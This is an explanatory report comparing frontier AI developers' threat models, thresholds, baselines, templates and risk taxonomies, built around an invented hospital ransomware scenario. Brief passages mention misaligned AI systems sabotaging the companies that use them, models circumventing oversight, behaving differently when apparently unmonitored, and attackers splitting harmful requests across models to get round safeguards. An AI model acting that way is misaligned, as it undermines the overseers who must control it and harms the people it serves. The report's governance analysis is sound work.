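# Shared and standardized threat models for frontier AI developers

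## What is an AI threat model, and why do developers' versions not match?

In AI safety, a threat model is a written account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and where an AI system would help or act. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, each write their own and use them to decide which dangerous abilities to test for and which safeguards to build. Various proposals would have developers share some of this work through common templates and vocabularies, scenarios that every developer assesses, official descriptions of attackers, or a maintained library. Supporters hope this would let outsiders compare developers' results and keep developers from repeating each other's work. The main worry is that developers working from the same account will all miss whatever it leaves out.

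### The parts of a threat model

A small criminal group with little technical skill might use an AI model in a ransomware attack on a hospital network, locking the hospital's files until it pays. A threat model for this case has five parts. The first is the actor, a handful of people who can follow instructions and rent services but could not build an intrusion tool themselves. The second is the route, in which the group gets into the network, spreads across it, locks patient records and demands money. The third is the step where the AI model matters, which for this group is the middle of the attack, when something unexpected happens and an amateur would normally get stuck. The fourth is the harm: postponed operations, diverted ambulances, perhaps deaths, and the cost of recovery. The fifth is the capability to test, which is whether the AI model can carry an intrusion through several stages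 of a simulated network for a user with no expertise.

Changing one part changes the test. If the actor were a state intelligence service, help with getting unstuck would matter little, and the developer would want to test whether the model can find previously unknown software flaws. Each concrete path from actor to harm is a threat scenario, and a threat model usually contains several. Some scenarios have no human attacker and start from a failure, such as an AI system sabotaging the company that relies on it.

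Threat modeling came to AI from cybersecurity and national security, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It says analysts can start with a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how a model might enable it, or start with what a model can do and project how somebody might misuse it. The Forum recommends combining the two approaches. Both rely on expert workshops, surveys, forecasts and tabletop exercises, because frontier AI has no record of component failures comparable to the one nuclear engineers use. The lack of such a record could by itself lead two competent teams to write different threat models.

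### From threat model to threshold

Developers turn their threat models into commitments in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies for identifying, testing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. The research organisation METR introduced the idea, and Anthropic and OpenAI issued the first frameworks in late 2023. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one.

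Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer must assess further or add safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) shows most plainly how these are derived. The company analyses the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then sets the threshold at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause that harm. In the hospital case, that would be the level at which the group stops getting stuck. When a model crosses a threshold, its release is not automatically blocked, but the developer has to judge whether deploying it or training it further would be acceptable with safeguards in place.

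Developers use "uplift" to mean how much a model increases an actor's chance of success, or reduces the cost, compared with a baseline. The baseline is the state of the world without the new model. Developers disagree about which world that is, and the disagreement matters enough that this report gives separate figures for it below.

### Where the documents differ

Four large developers revised their documents in 2026. The current texts are version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July; OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May; version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, from April; and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, announced in April in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The table compares them with the Microsoft and Amazon wording that METR and the Forum collected in 2025. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological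 and nuclear.

| Developer | Risk domains | Who or what causes the harm | Severity | Baseline or comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | People with basic technical training; well-resourced teams; the AI system itself | For novel weapons, events comparable to COVID-19 or worse | For novel weapons, the best AI models of 2023 |
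| OpenAI, May 2026 | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Small organisations in cyber; novices and experts in biology and chemistry; the AI system itself | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident | For novices in biology and chemistry, the tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment | People misusing released or stolen models; misaligned models | "Severe" harm, with a lower tier for "significant" harm | Other public models, when judging the risk left after safeguards |
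| Meta, April 2026 | Chemical and biological; cyber; loss of control | State and non-state actors, high- and low-skilled; the AI system itself | Catastrophic outcomes defined for each domain | Substantial contribution to a scenario; comparable models tracked alongside |
| Microsoft, as collected in 2025 | CBRN; cyber; advanced autonomy | Actors graded from low-skilled to expert | In cyber, highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Tools and information now available, open-weight models included |
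| Amazon, as collected in 2025 | CBRN; cyber; automated AI research | Non-experts in CBRN; moderately skilled actors in cyber | Severe risks to public safety | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search |

Whether the hospital attack meets a threshold depends on the developer. None of Anthropic's four thresholds concerns cyberattacks, so the attack triggers nothing in that document, though the company handles other harms, and the demands of particular laws, in separate policies. At OpenAI the attack comes close to the second of three cyber tiers, which covers models that give small organisations substantial uplift, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. Microsoft's "high" rating fits, since it applies to low-to-medium-skilled actors who mount disruptive attacks, including on critical infrastructure. Amazon's threshold requires a moderately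 skilled actor who discovers new, high-value vulnerabilities with the model's help, so a group that breaks in through a well-known weakness would not meet it. Meta's 2025 framework, as METR quotes it, had a ransom scenario, but the victim was a fully patched corporate network following the best security practice, and not every hospital's network meets that standard.

OpenAI keeps two lists of risk categories at once. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Its 2026 document uses the four categories that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies. OpenAI (2026) describes the older framework as still the foundation of its approach and the newer one as an account of how its practices align with legal requirements. It also acknowledges that the two may define catastrophic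 risk differently.

Developers also define skill levels differently. Someone with an undergraduate science degree and no weapons experience has a "basic technical background" at Anthropic, is "medium-skilled" at Microsoft, and would probably count as a "novice" at OpenAI. Definitions of "critical" differ too. Google DeepMind uses the word for its main threshold, the point where a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserves "critical" for dangers with no ready precedent and rates helping a novice make a known biological weapon one level lower, at "high". Microsoft rates a model "critical" if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled actor to make and deliver a known weapon. A reader who compared only the labels could conclude that one company's model was more dangerous than another's when both companies had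 found the same thing.

Severity thresholds also differ widely. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Anthropic deliberately does not adopt a statutory definition, and generally uses "catastrophic risk" to mean something like an existential threat or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. An attack on one hospital network that costs $20 million and kills nobody meets neither threshold. An analyst would have to enlarge the scenario, perhaps to an attack on a supplier that hundreds of hospitals share, before it clearly counted as a catastrophic risk.

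Some of this variety is reasonable. Meta has released models whose weights anyone can download, so it has to plan for different failures than a company that serves its models only through its own systems. But business differences don't seem to explain why developers use three different names for the same kind of person, a science graduate.

### Fixed and moving baselines

In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum found that its members measured risk against different baselines. Anthropic used a fixed baseline, measuring a model's risk, before safeguards, against the world of 2023. Meta counted only "net new" outcomes, which nobody could have achieved with existing tools, including other frontier models. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon used some form of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already available. OpenAI, for example, could adjust its safeguards if a rival had released a similarly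 capable system without comparable protections. It had to confirm that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, disclose it, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

In their current texts, several developers use both kinds of baseline for different decisions. For its biological and chemical threshold, OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, a fixed baseline that is older than Anthropic's. OpenAI compares the model with rivals' models later, when it decides how much protection the model needs. Anthropic still uses 2023 as the reference point for novel weapons, but it also allows arguments about marginal risk. If the industry's absolute risk is high and such an argument plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight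 body, must both approve the report. In Google DeepMind's September 2025 version, the lowest CBRN threshold used a world without generative AI as its baseline. The 2026 text does not limit the company to that baseline when it judges the risk that remains after safeguards. If other public models are similarly capable and have few protections, the text describes the added risk of one more as "likely low".

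Meta changed its test more visibly, from whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario in its 2025 framework to whether it would "substantially contribute" to one in the 2026 version. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* applies the new wording to a released model. Several models can meet the new test for the hospital attack, whereas at most one could meet the old test.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that low-skilled groups make 100 ransomware attempts on hospitals each year, that each success does $20 million of harm, and that 8% of attempts succeed once a new model is available. Expected harm with the model is 100 × 0.08 × $20 million, or $160 million a year. The added harm depends on the baseline the developer subtracts from that figure.

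| Baseline | Success rate without the new model | Yearly harm without it | Yearly harm with it | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older tools | 5% | $100 million | $160 million | $60 million |
| Models already available | 7% | $140 million | $160 million | $20 million |

Both figures for the model are correct, but they measure different things. The $60 million is how much worse off hospitals are now than before models of this kind existed. The $20 million is the harm the developer would prevent by withholding this one model, assuming the others stay available.

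Suppose also that a developer acts only when added harm exceeds $30 million. The threat model then justifies action if harm is measured against older tools, but not if it is measured against existing AI models. Now suppose three companies release models in turn, each raising the success rate by one percentage point, from 5% to 8% in total. Each release adds $20 million in annual harm compared with the models before it, so no company acts, and hospitals end up $60 million a year worse off. The Forum calls this "risk creep". A careless company can also start the process, because a poorly protected release raises the baseline against which its rivals measure their own models.

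A fixed baseline avoids the creep but has drawbacks. If the cautious developer in this example withheld its model, $40 million of the added harm would remain, and its customers would move to companies with weaker safeguards. The baseline also becomes outdated. Hospitals improve their defences and criminals learn from sources other than AI, so developers gradually become unable to restore the 2023 success rate by acting differently.

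The moving baseline is also hard to measure. To arrive at the 7%, a developer must know what this group can do with competitors' models, given how well those models' safeguards work in practice. Two developers could both adopt marginal risk and still get different numbers because they chose different rival models on different dates. The calculation also holds the number of attempts at 100. If the new model made attacks cheap enough to bring 150 attempts, harm with the model would be $240 million, and the added harm would be $140 million or $100 million, depending on the baseline. A wrong guess about the number of attempts could matter more than the choice of baseline.

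Publishing both absolute and marginal risk seems the obvious remedy, and Anthropic goes some way towards it by committing to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. This helps someone reading one company's report, but comparing two companies' reports still requires both to have measured marginal risk from the same baseline.

### Five things developers could share

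Proposals for common threat models differ in what they would make common. There are five candidates, and the hospital case looks different under each.

- A template is a form with headings to fill in. Every developer would state the actor, route, decisive step, harm and capability to test, but each would write its own hospital attack, or leave it out.
- A vocabulary fixes what the words mean, so that "low-skilled" describes the same people at Microsoft and at OpenAI. Risk taxonomies, which are ordered lists of kinds of risk without the causal steps, can supply part of it.
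- A reference scenario is a threat scenario that a common author writes once and every developer assesses. All of them would test their models against the same attack on the same hospital network.
- A reference adversary is a standard description of an attacker's numbers, skills, resources and tools, against which developers judge their defences. It would settle who is in the criminal group and leave open what the group attacks.
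- A common baseline settles what the model's effect is measured against: the 5% or the 7%, and as of which date.

Developers can share one of these without sharing the others. Two developers with the same template, vocabulary, scenario and adversary could still report $60 million and $20 million for identical models if each chose its own baseline. Their results would lack comparability (the property that two developers' results differ only because their models or safeguards differ). A common baseline would not change how a company treats the hospital attack if its framework has no threshold for cyberattacks.

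## What would a common template ask developers to write down?

A template requires less agreement than the other four things developers could share, because each company still writes its own entries. Four organisations have published formats that could serve as a starting point, although none designed its format solely for recording threat models.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample policy for a fictional developer, with placeholders for real companies to fill in. It is based mainly on the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, and anyone may copy it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is a guide to reporting on models that companies use in-house, often for weeks or months before release. It is meant to let companies satisfy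 the rules of the EU, California and New York with a single report. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies a method that the lab developed with Concordia AI. SaferAI's *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts methods from aviation and nuclear power.

### How much of the path to harm each format covers

The formats differ most in how much of the causal path a developer has to spell out. Campos and colleagues want the most detail. They want developers to break each path into measurable steps, such as a criminal group using a language model to find vulnerabilities, and estimate how likely or how damaging each step is. Nuclear and aviation engineers already do this with event trees, which trace the consequences of an initial event, and fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to its possible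 causes. Under the proposal, developers would also record their methods, the experts they consulted and the scenarios they identified.

Shanghai AI Lab divides a threat into the deployment environment (where and how the model runs), the threat source and the enabling capability. It combines these to define "red lines", which are outcomes it considers intolerable, and "yellow lines", which are concrete scenarios that could contribute to those outcomes. In July 2025 the lab published results for 18 models in seven risk areas. Newer models have long overtaken the ones it tested, but the exercise showed that one team can run the same analysis on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba. It also exposed a limit of the three-part scheme, because the lab could not rule out that most of the models had crossed a yellow line for biological and chemical risks.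 The lab wrote that any firmer claim would need detailed threat modelling.

Delaney and colleagues organise their guide around two sources of harm: an AI system that misbehaves on its own initiative, and an employee or contractor who abuses privileged access. For each, developers report evidence about means, motive and opportunity. The guide leaves out external attackers who act without an insider, so the hospital attackers from the previous section would appear in such a report only if they recruited one. The guide lists many kinds of evidence but has no field for a step-by-step route.

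METR's template contains a ransomware scenario in which an AI system automates the choice of targets, the break-in and the later stages of the attack, and strikes several victims whose disruption will spread through supply chains. The developer fills in the damage, which the template gives as "$X billion". The scenario doesn't specify the attackers' skill level, whereas the template's biological scenario specifies somebody with basic knowledge of biology. In an earlier edition of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, the damage exceeded $10 billion and each scenario appeared directly under the threshold it illustrated. METR later moved the scenarios to a separate list, which it labels as optional examples. Developers can now edit the scenarios and the thresholds independently, which is convenient but makes it easier for the two to stop matching.

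| What the developer records | METR | Delaney and colleagues | Shanghai AI Lab | Campos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what causes harm | Part of each scenario, sometimes unspecified | The AI system or an insider | Threat source | Part of the scenario steps |
| Path to harm | Short example scenarios | Broad outcomes, such as theft of the model | Concrete scenarios (yellow lines) | Discrete, measurable steps |
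| What the model can do | Tiers based on expert working time, in cyber | Means | Enabling capability | Risk indicator with a threshold |
| Protection | Safeguards listed for each tier | Access controls, monitoring and tests of both | Stronger safeguards in the yellow zone | Control indicator with a threshold |
| When risk is too high | A judgement that compares the model with the tiers and safeguards | Meaningfully more risk than public systems pose | Red lines | A stated risk tolerance |

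### Connecting the scenario to a threshold

A developer can describe the hospital attack well and still choose a threshold unrelated to it. In METR's November 2025 version, a model reaches the lower cyber tier when it can solve, half the time, offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours, and the higher tier when it can do the same for 40-hour challenges. The earlier edition set the threshold at autonomous attacks with the sophistication and scale of state operations. A threshold in hours is much easier to test, but a reader can't tell from it whether an amateur group could now lock a hospital's files. METR acknowledges that benchmark scores don't map clearly to the capacity for real-world harm.

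Campos and colleagues try to close this gap with a calculation. A developer, or preferably a regulator, first sets a risk tolerance, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. The developer then chooses a key risk indicator, which measures what the model can do, and a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. The scenario connects the two indicators, so the developer can calculate the minimum strength of the safeguards from the risk tolerance and the model's ability.

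The invented hospital figures from the previous section (100 attempts a year, $20 million per success, and a success rate that the model raises from 5% to 8%) show how this works. Suppose the tolerance is $30 million of added harm a year, and that the safeguards deny the group any useful help in a share *c* of attempts, which then succeed at the old rate. The added harm is

100 × 0.03 × $20 million × (1 − *c*) = $60 million × (1 − *c*).

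To stay within the tolerance, the safeguards must work in at least 50% of attempts. If a stronger model raised the success rate to 11%, the added harm would be $120 million × (1 − *c*), and the safeguards would have to work in at least 75% of attempts. A developer whose safeguards worked 60% of the time could release the weaker model but not the stronger one. Campos and colleagues would have the developer pause development until the safeguards improved.

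The weak point is the three-percentage-point rise, since nobody can observe it directly. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts with the Delphi method, in which a panel gives estimates over several rounds. Experts might estimate which cybersecurity task a model would have to complete before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company rose by ten percentage points. Developers could then use a set of such tasks as the risk indicator, and a score on it would correspond to an estimated change in real-world risk.

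Developers can also make the same connection in words. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) offers a format for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The developer starts with a risk model, derives "proxy tasks" that stand in for the dangerous activity, specifies how to test them, and attaches the results. This avoids percentages that look invented, but makes it harder to say how good the safeguards need to be.

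### What the laws require

The EU's voluntary code of practice prescribes the most content. *AI Act Documents* describes it as a tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, and its safety and security chapter concerns only providers of the most advanced models. Companies that do not sign the code still have to show that they comply with the Act.

Under Measure 2.1, signatories follow a structured process to list a model's systemic risks, considering the nature and source of each, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). Under Measure 4.1, according to the institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), they set clear and measurable thresholds for each risk, base them on evidence that includes evaluations and modelling, and explain how the thresholds guide their decisions. The chapter's own text, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*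 (2025), adds that assessments should cover, where reasonably foreseeable, the software around a model and the computing power available when it runs. That could change the answer for the hospital, because a model that helps an amateur only a little in a chat window might help much more inside a program that lets it operate other tools.

METR's template shows how a company might turn these duties into scenarios. Its imaginary developer promises to write scenarios for every risk it identifies and to combine them with evaluation results and incident reports to estimate the probability and severity of harm. According to Delaney and colleagues, Measure 7.2 also requires the developer to explain in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable. But METR notes that the Code doesn't prescribe the template's tiers, and the template's scenarios are only examples. So the signatory has to do the modelling,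 but it largely chooses the attackers, routes and numbers itself.

That choice can affect how much testing a later model receives. METR's template allows a lighter assessment for a new model that is similar to an earlier, acceptably safe one, and one of the conditions is that the new model raises no materially different risk scenarios. A company whose only cyber scenario was "cyberattack on critical infrastructure" would rarely find a new one, so it would do less work than a company that had separated amateurs attacking poorly maintained hospitals from experts attacking hardened power grids. A common template could reduce this incentive to be vague by specifying how detailed a scenario has to be.

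California and New York require large developers to publish a framework, but they leave most of its substance to the company and set no minimum standard for it. According to Delaney and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act have substantially identical text. The framework, published with necessary redactions, must cover a list of topics. One is how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Another, which METR quotes from SB 53, is how the company defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Companies must follow their published framework and report on internal-use risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

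This fits awkwardly with SB 53's stated purpose. California's legislators called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" by frontier developers, in a finding that *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) reproduces. The reporting is mandatory, but two companies could meet the threshold provision with documents as different as the ones in the previous section. Neither, it seems, would have to explain how a capability leads to a hospital losing its records.

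The laws still push companies towards common documents indirectly. Between August and November 2025, METR revised its template to cover SB 53 as well as the EU Code. It added a section on internal-use risk reports and a new test for selecting risks, based on whether a model's conduct would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. SB 53 also requires developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". METR's imaginary developer responds with a long list of sources, including NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from the US standards agency, cited only for red-teaming practices (testing a system by simulated attack). If a threat-model template became an industry-consensus practice, companies would have to address it in their frameworks without any change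 to the law.

### A completed template for the hospital attack

The table below combines the four formats. It takes the access field from Shanghai AI Lab, the tolerance and safeguard fields from Campos and colleagues, and the last two fields from Delaney and colleagues. All the figures are invented.

| Field | Entry | Common, or the developer's own? |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Five people who can follow instructions and rent services but could not build an intrusion tool | Common |
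| Target | A regional hospital network with some well-known weaknesses still unrepaired | Common |
| Route | Break in, spread across the network, lock patient records, demand a ransom | Common |
| Decisive step | The middle of the attack, when something unexpected happens and an unaided amateur gets stuck | Common, but needs revision as models improve |
| Harm | $20 million per successful attack, postponed operations, possibly deaths | Common |
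| Baseline | 5 of 100 yearly attempts succeed with older tools | Common, if developers agree on a date |
| Capability test | People without expertise attempt an intrusion on a simulated hospital network, with and without the model | Common |
| Test result | Experts estimate from the test that success would rise from 5% to 8% | Depends on the model |
| Access | Hosted service, identity checks for advanced cyber work, no downloadable weights | Depends on the deployment |
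| Risk tolerance | At most $30 million of added harm a year | Common if a regulator sets it |
| Safeguard result | Safeguards deny useful help in 60% of attempts; the tolerance requires 50% | Depends on the safeguards |
| Remaining risk | $24 million of added harm a year, so release is acceptable | Depends on the model, safeguards and deployment |
| Counterarguments and omissions | Cheaper attacks could mean more than 100 attempts; no estimate for groups that use several companies' models | Mostly the developer's own |
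| Next review | After a rise in the model's abilities or access, or a serious incident; otherwise in three months | Common |

More than half the rows could be the same for every developer, and writing those rows takes outside expertise. For example, a company that builds language models has no special knowledge of how hospitals maintain their networks or how much damage an interrupted surgery schedule does. Each developer knows how its own model performed and how often its safeguards worked, and an outsider would want to see differences between companies in those rows.

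Suppose a second developer has an equally capable model but releases the weights for anyone to download. Users can remove the model's safeguards, so the safeguard result might be close to 0% rather than 60%. The added harm would then be about $60 million a year, twice the tolerance. The two companies would reach opposite conclusions from the common rows, and a reader could trace the difference to the access and safeguard fields. With separate threat models, the reader would first have to work out whether the companies had assumed the same attackers.

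The division between common and individual rows isn't always neat. The entry for the decisive step describes an amateur who needs help when stuck, but a sufficiently capable model might run the whole attack, leaving no middle stage for the group to get stuck in. If the common entry stayed the same, every developer would keep testing whether its model helps with a problem that no longer exists. The row on omissions has a different problem. METR's earlier edition warns that attackers can split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests and spread them across several models, and no developer could estimate that risk from its own records alone.

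Some entries would also be unsuitable for publication. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies report on insider threats to regulators in a confidential annex, because a description of access controls and monitoring can help a malicious employee get around them. Similarly, the row on safeguards could help an attacker by disclosing that they fail 40% of the time, and would help even more by disclosing when they fail. The public version of a completed template might therefore omit some of the information needed to compare two developers' conclusions.

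A template for criminals also needs changes before it can describe an AI system that sabotages the company using it. The form has no row for motive because the hospital attackers clearly want money. With a misaligned model, much of the dispute is about whether it is inclined to cause harm at all. Delaney and colleagues expect evidence about motive to become the most important kind in the long run, since sufficiently capable and widely deployed models may have both the means and the opportunity to cause harm. That evidence comes from different sources, such as tests that give a model an apparently unmonitored chance to misbehave, or attempts to detect deception in its internal workings. A common template would probably need two versions, or at least a motive field that could be kept short in most entries about human attackers.

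### Would developers just fill in the boxes?

The main objection to templates is that a company can complete every field without thinking about the threat. In METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a shorter template for developers whose models trail the leading ones, the threshold for advanced cyber offence is a blank line, and a single bracketed placeholder stands in for the scenarios. A company could write one phrase in the blank, delete the placeholder and publish the result. The longer template supplies finished prose, which makes copying even easier. METR says on the first page that it doesn't believe the text is state of the art or would reduce risks to acceptable levels. A company could still copy the ransomware scenario without considering who might carry out such an attack.

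Defenders of templates reply that free text makes it easier to leave out the causal steps. *Safety case template for frontier AI* observes that developers' current use of risk models, proxy tasks and evaluations supports only an implicit argument that the whole system is safe. Campos and colleagues similarly complain that developers reveal their risk tolerance only through their choice of safeguards, in a way that most outsiders can't interpret. Neither side cites a comparison of reports written with and without a template, so both have to argue from how the forms work.

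In the hospital case, a company writing without a template could report that its evaluations "found no evidence that the model would enable catastrophic attacks on critical infrastructure". That might be true, but a reader would not know whether the company had considered amateurs or had only tested whether experts could break into well-defended targets. With the composite template, the company would have to name an actor and a decisive step. It could still write that the model "may assist at various stages", but a regulator could see that this names no decisive step and send the entry back.

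A plausible entry copied from somebody else is harder to catch. Headings alone would miss it, but fields that constrain each other help. If a company adopts the common scenario and reports that its model raises the success rate by six percentage points, the safeguard field has to contain at least 75%, and a copied 50% would be an obvious mistake. This makes Campos and colleagues' approach more resistant to box-filling than METR's separate lists of tiers and scenarios.

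The drawback is that developers may be tempted to write precise numbers that nobody can support. Suppose experts estimate that the model raises the success rate by one to five percentage points. The added harm before safeguards is then between $20 million and $100 million, and the required success rate for the safeguards is between zero and 70%. A company whose safeguards succeed 60% of the time could pass or fail depending on which end of the range it picked. Delaney and colleagues propose that developers state and bound such uncertainty, and present the strongest counterarguments to their own conclusions. A template should therefore allow a range, even if the company then has to defend a decision that the numbers don't settle.

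Delaney and colleagues also propose a rule that addresses both sides of the dispute. A developer may leave out a listed kind of evidence if it explains why that evidence would be uninformative in its case. Without an explanation, readers can't distinguish a deliberate omission from an oversight. They cite METR's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5, in which METR stated that certain sabotage tests were unnecessary because the model had limited ability to act autonomously. If the rule were applied to scenarios, a developer could skip the hospital attack by explaining, for instance, that its model couldn't write or run code. Outsiders could then check the explanation. A company with nothing to add could give a short, honest answer, which should reduce the pressure to pad the form.

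The rule only covers items already on the list, so its coverage depends on who writes the list. Delaney and colleagues encourage regulators and industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum to produce the standard templates. A regulator could require companies to use its template, while an industry body would know more about which tests developers can run.

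## Can risk taxonomies and repositories supply a common vocabulary?

A regulator who collected completed templates from ten developers would struggle to sort them if one company filed the hospital attack under "cyber offence", another under "critical infrastructure" and a third under "fraud". Researchers build risk taxonomies partly to prevent this. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) points out that people use the same name for different risks and different names for the same risk. "Privacy", for example, can mean that a model doesn't leak its training data or that a government doesn't watch its citizens. Several large taxonomies already exist, so developers might be able to adopt one rather than negotiate a new vocabulary.

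### How researchers built the MIT repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database of risks that its maintainers, based at MIT and the University of Queensland, compile from other people's taxonomies. In April 2024 they searched an academic database and seven preprint collections. These searches, along with citation searches and experts' suggestions, produced 17,288 documents. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts using software that learned from their choices and put likely candidates first, so they could stop after 7,945. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Later recommendations added 31, bringing the total to 74.

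Five researchers then copied out each document's risks, staying close to the original wording. To sort them, the team took an existing taxonomy, tried to classify the risks with it, changed whatever didn't fit, and repeated this until the categories were stable. They did this twice, because some authors classify risks by cause and others by the kind of harm.

The causal taxonomy classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it occurred before or after the model was deployed. Each of these three questions also has an "other" answer. The domain taxonomy began as a list of risks from language models, to which the team added categories such as attacks on AI systems and failures of governance. It now has seven domains, such as "malicious actors and misuse", divided into 24 subdomains.

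The database held more than 700 risks when it launched in 2024, according to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. The March 2026 version has 1,725 entries, though a single risk can have ten entries if ten frameworks mention it. The team excluded 87 entries from the causal coding because they didn't describe a risk, including one that read only "Governance - Regulation".

The repository's best-known finding is how little each framework covers. In 2024 the average framework covered about a third of the subdomains, and the most thorough one missed about 30% of the risks. FM magazine's *Research uncovers 'critical' knowledge gaps in AI governance* reported that companies were overlooking nearly two-thirds of the subdomains, but the researchers had studied published frameworks, many of them academic papers, rather than company practice. By 2026 the average was still a third (8 of 24), with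 a range from 1 to 20. Low coverage isn't necessarily a fault, because somebody writing about chatbots has little reason to discuss the energy use of data centres. But a developer that used a single framework as its checklist would probably miss many risks.

The repository is also less useful for threat modelling than its size suggests, because a threat model needs detail about one path to harm. Slattery and colleagues wanted broad lists, so they excluded documents about a single kind of risk or a single sector. A detailed study of AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, for example, would not have qualified.

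### What other taxonomies record

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) draws its categories from the policies of governments and AI companies. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a safety test for models, is built on those categories. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains two collections of attack techniques, ATT&CK for computer systems in general and ATLAS for AI systems. Cisco, which makes network equipment, combined attacks on AI systems and harmful outputs in one taxonomy, described in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025).

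| Taxonomy | What one entry is | Size | How an entry gets in | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT repository | A risk, as an earlier framework described it | 1,725 entries in 24 subdomains | The team reviews suggested documents twice a year | Researchers who label incidents or compare frameworks |
| AIR | A risk that a government or company policy names | 314 categories | Researchers read policies line by line | Builders of safety benchmarks |
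| ATLAS | A technique for attacking an AI system | 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in September 2025 | Contributors submit proposals; MITRE publishes monthly | Teams that defend AI systems or simulate attacks on them |
| ATT&CK | A technique that real attackers have used | 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for business networks | MITRE checks public evidence; updates come about every six months | Network defenders, including very large companies |
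| Cisco | An attacker's method or a type of harmful output | 112 sub-techniques, 25 of them types of harmful output | Cisco updates the list | Intended for organisations that test, filter or monitor AI systems |

AIR comes closest to a vocabulary that companies have already accepted, because much of it comes from their own rules for users. It compares eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China with 16 company policies from nine developers. OpenAI and Google both restricted unqualified legal, medical and financial advice but worded the restrictions differently, so AIR uses shared categories for them. It lists accounting and government services separately because only Google's policy mentioned them.

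However, AIR's researchers deliberately left out frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which developers describe their most severe scenarios, because they wanted to compare what companies legally prohibit with what governments prohibit. Combining every jurisdiction's rules also makes it politically hard for an American developer to adopt the whole list. AIR includes categories from Chinese policies, such as "subverting state power", and its researchers say that making companies avoid some of these risks amounts to censorship.

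ATLAS has broad support from industry. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the hospital company HCA Healthcare, among others, with contributing to a recent round of work that produced more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. But ATLAS covers little of the hospital attack, because it lists ways to attack an AI system, and the criminals are using one to attack a hospital. It would help describe how they got around the model's safeguards, but not what they did afterwards.

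Chang and colleagues compare their own taxonomy for Cisco with four alternatives on seven measures, and only theirs scores "yes" on all seven. They give ATLAS a "no" for coverage of AI agents and tools. But according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), ATLAS added techniques for AI agents in September 2025, three months before Cisco published its comparison. Because several organisations are promoting their own lists, developers are unlikely to settle on one without outside pressure.

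### Coding the hospital attack

The MIT and Cisco definitions give the following codes for the hospital attack and three variations.

| Scenario | MIT | Cisco |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur criminals use a model to lock a hospital's records | 4.2, cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; human, intentional, after deployment | 15.1.1, malware and exploits; 15.1.2, cyber abuse |
| A state intelligence service uses a model to shut down a power grid | The same | The same |
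| A novice uses a model to make a chemical weapon | The same | 15.1.18, weapons and CBRN |
| An AI system sabotages the company using it, on its own initiative | 7.1, AI pursuing its own goals; AI, intentional, after deployment | No obvious code |

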